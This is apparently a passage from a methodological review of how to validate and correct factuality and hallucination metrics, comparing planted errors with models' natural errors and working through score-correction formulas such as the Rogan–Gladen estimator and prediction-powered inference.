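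Results from planted errors may not hold for a model's own errors, even when the planted errors are of the right kinds. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) describes models trained to notice planted mistakes in tasks such as multiplication and Sudoku. The planted mistakes closely matched the frequency of the mistakes the models made, but the models recognized far fewer of their own mistakes than of the planted ones.

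The mix of error types matters too. *ToolHACE* (2026), which covers answers based on the output of software tools, found that the planted and natural mixes were similar overall, but that the natural answers had more omissions. Detectors were weak on omissions, so their average score on the planted errors would somewhat overstate their performance on natural ones.

Some experiments that seem to compare planted errors with natural ones actually compare two kinds of planted errors. *The Semantic Illusion* (2025) reports that a detector based on text similarity worked perfectly when the wrong answers came from other questions but failed completely on HaluEval, whose errors the paper describes as real. Belikova and Rykov class HaluEval as synthetic because a language model wrote its false answers on request. The experiment therefore shows that answers swapped in from other questions are too easy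 to detect, but it doesn't show how the detector performs on natural errors.

It is also hard to show that planted errors resemble natural ones when there are few natural errors to compare. *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark of false citations, compares planted and natural ones by title length, number of authors and year. The tests found no significant difference for six of nine types, but with only about 5 to 20 natural examples per type, they could easily have missed one. The paper leaves open whether the two kinds are equivalent.

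### Do metrics keep their ranking?

Evidence is mixed on whether the metric that does best on planted errors also does best on natural text. Eigler and colleagues found that the agreement between the two rankings, which they call meta-correlation, could be nearly perfect for questions in Czech and close to zero for news summaries. In Sharma and colleagues' test on CT reports, the rankings matched only at the highest error level. A good ranking on planted errors is a reason to try a metric, but the ranking needs checking on the kind of text the metric will be used on.

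### How a metric's mistakes distort comparisons between models

Even a metric validated on natural errors can mislead when used to compare models. In *Verify with Caution*, Godbole and Jia (2025) tested five metrics on 14 sets of human-labelled claims. The two best, GPT-4 Turbo and Bespoke-MiniCheck, had nearly equal balanced accuracy (the average of the rates at which a metric accepts supported claims and rejects unsupported ones). Yet on five of the sets, they agreed on fewer than half of the claims that at least one of them flagged.

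Two metrics with equal balanced accuracy can also give very different estimates of how much is false. Suppose one metric accepts 90% of true claims and 50% of false ones, and another accepts 60% and 20%. Both have a balanced accuracy of 70%. If 10% of a model's claims are false, the first metric marks 14% of the claims as false and the second marks 44%. Godbole and Jia found a smaller difference on summaries of media interviews, where GPT-4 Turbo underestimated the room for improvement by 12.3 points and a version of MiniCheck with the same balanced accuracy overestimated it by 11.2.

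Such errors varied between models, so they could affect the ranking. On one set of news summaries, GPT-4 Turbo overestimated the room for improvement by 7.3 points for small models and 0.8 points for large ones, which makes the small models look worse by comparison. On average, GPT-4 Turbo disagreed with the human labels on whether two models differed significantly for 26% of pairs, and Bespoke-MiniCheck did so for 20%. Neither metric ever reversed the direction of a significant difference.

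The metrics also depended on word overlap. They tended to reject well-supported claims in new wording and accept false claims that copied most of the source. In summaries and long answers, they caught only about half of the false claims with high overlap. A planted error that changes one word leaves the overlap high, so these metrics may miss it more often than a natural error in freer wording.

### Correcting a reported score

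An experimenter who knows a metric's probabilities of accepting a true claim ($a$) and a false one ($b$) can correct its score $S$ by solving the response formula, $S=a-(a-b)q$, for the share of false claims:

$$q=\frac{a-S}{a-b}$$

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper. With $a=0.9$, $b=0.3$ and a score of 0.78, it gives $q=0.12/0.6$, or 20%.

The difference between planted and natural errors matters most here. Suppose planted errors give $b=0.3$, but the metric accepts half of the model's subtler natural errors. Then $b$ is really 0.5, and the same score means that 30% of the claims are false. If the metric accepts 70% of the natural errors, 60% of the claims are false.

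The correction also adds uncertainty, because $a$ and $b$ are estimates. If the metric scores $n$ claims, and $a$ and $b$ come from $n_T$ true and $n_F$ false claims with known labels, the standard error is approximately

$$\text{SE}(q)\approx\frac{1}{a-b}\sqrt{\frac{S(1-S)}{n}+(1-q)^2\frac{a(1-a)}{n_T}+q^2\frac{b(1-b)}{n_F}}$$

With 2,000 scored claims, 200 labelled true claims and 50 labelled false ones, the 95% interval in the first example runs from about 12% to 28%. Scoring a million more claims would hardly narrow it, because most of the uncertainty comes from the few labelled claims. The interval leaves out 30%, the right answer if $b$ is 0.5, because it accounts for the small number of labels but not for the possibility that they cover the wrong kind of error.

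With $b=0.85$ instead of 0.3, the same numbers of claims would give an interval extending more than 80 points on either side, making the correction useless. Lee and colleagues provide an interval that includes the uncertainty in both error rates, and a way to divide the labelling between correct and incorrect answers that narrows the interval.

### Recent attempts at correction

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies the correction to a judge that decides whether two review comments make a similar point. The judge recognized 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 different ones. The paper gets an interval by redrawing the papers and the two error rates at random 10,000 times and repeating the correction each time. It assumes the judge's error rates are the same for all 65,704 pairs.

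Other studies show where the method breaks down:

- In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), one error rate for film recommendations rested on three labels, and three of the four corrected rates fell below zero.
- In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a judge reported no faults in a batch of an AI agent's conversations, although human reviewers confirmed 23. The formula can't recover faults from a count of zero.
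- In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026), the interval for a corrected difference between two conditions included zero, so the difference could no longer serve as a main result.

Godbole and Jia tested the correction on errors that models made. They estimated Bespoke-MiniCheck's error rates on one model's output, then used them to correct the scores of five other models. The table shows the gap, in percentage points, between the estimated and human-labelled shares of unsupported claims, averaged over the choice of the first model.

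| Type of text | No correction | Formula | Adjusted cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN and Daily Mail summaries | 3.9 | 15.3 | 1.9 |
| Recent news summaries | 3.0 | 10.5 | 2.3 |
| Answers to search questions | 14.4 | 7.2 | 3.4 |
| Descriptions of businesses | 15.4 | 26.9 | 6.0 |

The formula made the estimates worse in three of the four cases. It was worst when the error rates came from the most accurate model, whose output had too few false claims to estimate $b$. In that case, the average error on CNN and Daily Mail summaries rose from 4.5 to 65.6 points. Adjusting the metric's cutoff until its estimate was right for the first model worked better every time, but a judge that returns only a verdict has no cutoff to adjust.

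The error rates can also depend on who wrote the text. *RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) had judges grade students' and language models' solutions to the same mathematics problems. One judge, Gemini 3 Pro, was off by at least two points on 28.7% of the students' solutions but only 12.8% of the models'. None of the mistakes in the solutions were planted, but error rates measured on one group would still give wrong corrections for the other.

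*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* describes an alternative, prediction-powered inference, which doesn't need $a$ or $b$. People label a random sample of the model's own output, and the metric scores both that sample and a much larger set. In its simplest form, the estimate is

$$\text{share true}=\text{human share in sample}+(\text{metric's share in large set}-\text{metric's share in sample})$$

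Suppose people find 72% of the sampled claims true, while the metric marks 79% of the sample and 78% of the large set as true. The metric's figure is one point lower for the large set, so the estimate for that set is 71% true, or 29% false. The metric can miss any kind of error without biasing this estimate, because it is used only to adjust the human figure for differences between the sample and the large set. The drawback is that people must label a sample of claims from every model.

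### Combining planted errors with a labelled natural sample

A mixed design uses planted errors to find which errors a metric misses and how its score changes as errors are added, and natural errors to find how much those misses matter. *OptArgus* (2026), for example, tests detectors of faults in AI-written mathematical models on clean examples, examples with one planted fault, and 6,292 outputs from 13 language models. The finer detail comes from the planted faults. Experts gave the natural outputs only broad labels, because one output can contain several interacting faults and the finer categories were hard to tell apart.

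The natural sample for testing a factuality metric should be drawn at random from the output of the model under study, and people should label its claims without seeing the metric's verdicts. The annotators for HalluPeer worked this way. In the study of recommenders, the labelling form showed the judge's verdict, which may have biased the labels towards that verdict. Labelling only the claims that the metric flags would save money but would not detect the errors it misses.

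The experimenter then sorts the natural errors by type and compares the metric's acceptance rate for each type with the rate for planted errors. If the rates match, the experimenter can estimate each type's rate precisely from the planted errors and take the proportions of the types from the natural sample. Suppose a metric accepts 10% of wrong names and 70% of wrong causes. If 80% of the planted errors are wrong names and the rest wrong causes, $b$ is 0.22. If 40% of the natural errors are wrong names and the rest wrong causes, $b$ is 0.46. With $a=0.9$ and a score of 0.78, changing $b$ from 0.22 to 0.46 raises the corrected share of false claims from about 18% to 27%.

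If a metric accepts planted and natural errors of the same type at different rates, as with the image captions, reweighting won't help. The correction must then use natural errors alone, and planted errors are useful only for finding blind spots and comparing versions of a metric. Checking whether the rates match takes many labels. If 10% of claims are false, labelling 500 claims yields about 50 natural errors, enough to estimate an acceptance rate near 50% to within about 14 points, but only for all types together. At the rate of errors in the peer reviews, finding 50 would take about 2,900 reviews. Semi-natural errors could supply some of the missing examples, as long as the random sample is still used to estimate how common each type is.
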